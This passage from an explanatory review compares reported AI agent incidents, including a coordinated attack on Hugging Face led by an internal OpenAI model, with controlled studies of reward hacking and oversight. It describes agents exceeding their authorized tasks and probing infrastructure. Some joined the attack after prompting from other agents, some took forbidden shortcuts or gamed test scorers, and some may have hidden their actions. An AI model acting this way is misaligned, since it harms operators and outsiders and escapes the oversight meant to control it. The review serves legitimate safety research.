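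Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. That rate may not apply to agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and the analysis covers only those that used the board. Some agents that found the board also refused to take part. In one transcript, an agent hesitated because the attack was outside its task, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and gave a deadline. This looks like the influence of teammates, though an agent already inclined to attack might have accepted any excuse.

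The model that drove the attack was also unusual. It was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In a separate summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that probing of the surrounding systems and unauthorized communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and it thinks training reinforced the probing. A model trained differently might not have attacked under the same conditions, but Wijk and colleagues could not test this because they could not run the internal model themselves.

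After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. This is better evidence than the incident itself, because OpenAI changed the setup on purpose. But the harness and the prompt changed together, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

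People also disagree about whether the agents' environment or their choices deserve more attention. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes one critic who objects to the phrase "going rogue" because people had asked the agents to hack and given them the means. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, notes that agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorized. These views are compatible. Asking agents to hack during a test makes hacking more likely, but it doesn't explain why some agents noted that an attack was unauthorized and carried on, while others stopped.

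### How the reports compare with controlled tests

The reports match the experiments most closely on blocked tasks. Agents in *Instrumental Choices* took forbidden shortcuts far more often when the official procedure could not succeed, and Thaman's agents cheated more on harder variants of the same tasks. METR found routine cheating on hard tasks, and the Hugging Face attack began with tasks that agents could not solve. Rogero reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked some commands for fetching code from GitHub, agents tried others.

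OpenAI also blames the lack of a safe way to give up. This fits the *ImpossibleBench* result that GPT-5 cheated much less when it could stop and ask for a human. OpenAI plans to reward agents for stopping or asking for clarification when a task is broken. It is also adding monitoring, isolating agents more strictly and training them to distrust unauthorized instructions. If incidents become rarer, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

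The attack in the Hugging Face incident spread much as cheating did in Vaid's experiments. Some agents in the incident also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own score in order to help the others. An agent that cared only about its own reward would have no obvious reason to do this. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorized cooperation generalized from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

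Supervision is harder to compare. In the shutdown tests, telling agents about a reviewer had weak and inconsistent effects. OpenAI's account suggests that monitoring would have mattered a great deal, but mainly because someone could have stopped the agents sooner. Stopping agents sooner limits the harm they do without making them less willing to do it. The agents did care about the automatic scorer's checks, but Greenblatt notes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

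The reports are consistent with several of the earlier findings on length, but they don't cleanly test its effect. In *SpecBench*, the largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, so a passing score on the visible tests was less reliable for large programs. METR's 16% figure also means that some apparent successes on long tasks are not real. In SWE-Marathon, however, no detected exploit earned a reward, probably in part because its designers had closed loopholes in advance.

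Desai and colleagues also show why long runs may be risky even with careful preparation. Several attempts to cheat took more than 30 steps, which a short task might not allow. Attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task, which fits Thaman's explanation of why agents take shortcuts.

METR's 16% and Transluce's 2% can't be used to compare how often agents cheat in tests and in real use, because they measure different things. METR counted cheating among apparent successes on its longest tasks, whereas Transluce counted only severe cases among all sessions, including many in which the agent had nothing to evade.

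Famous incidents can also mislead because people hear about an agent when it causes an outage or harms an outsider. This makes teams of agents and dramatic break-ins seem more typical than they are. An agent that skips a check on a small change attracts no attention, and one that successfully hides what it did may never appear in the records. The newest models also tend to get the longest jobs and the widest access, so a rise in incidents among long-running agents could come from the models, the access or the length of the work. Rogero finds mixed evidence even on whether more capable models reward hack more often.
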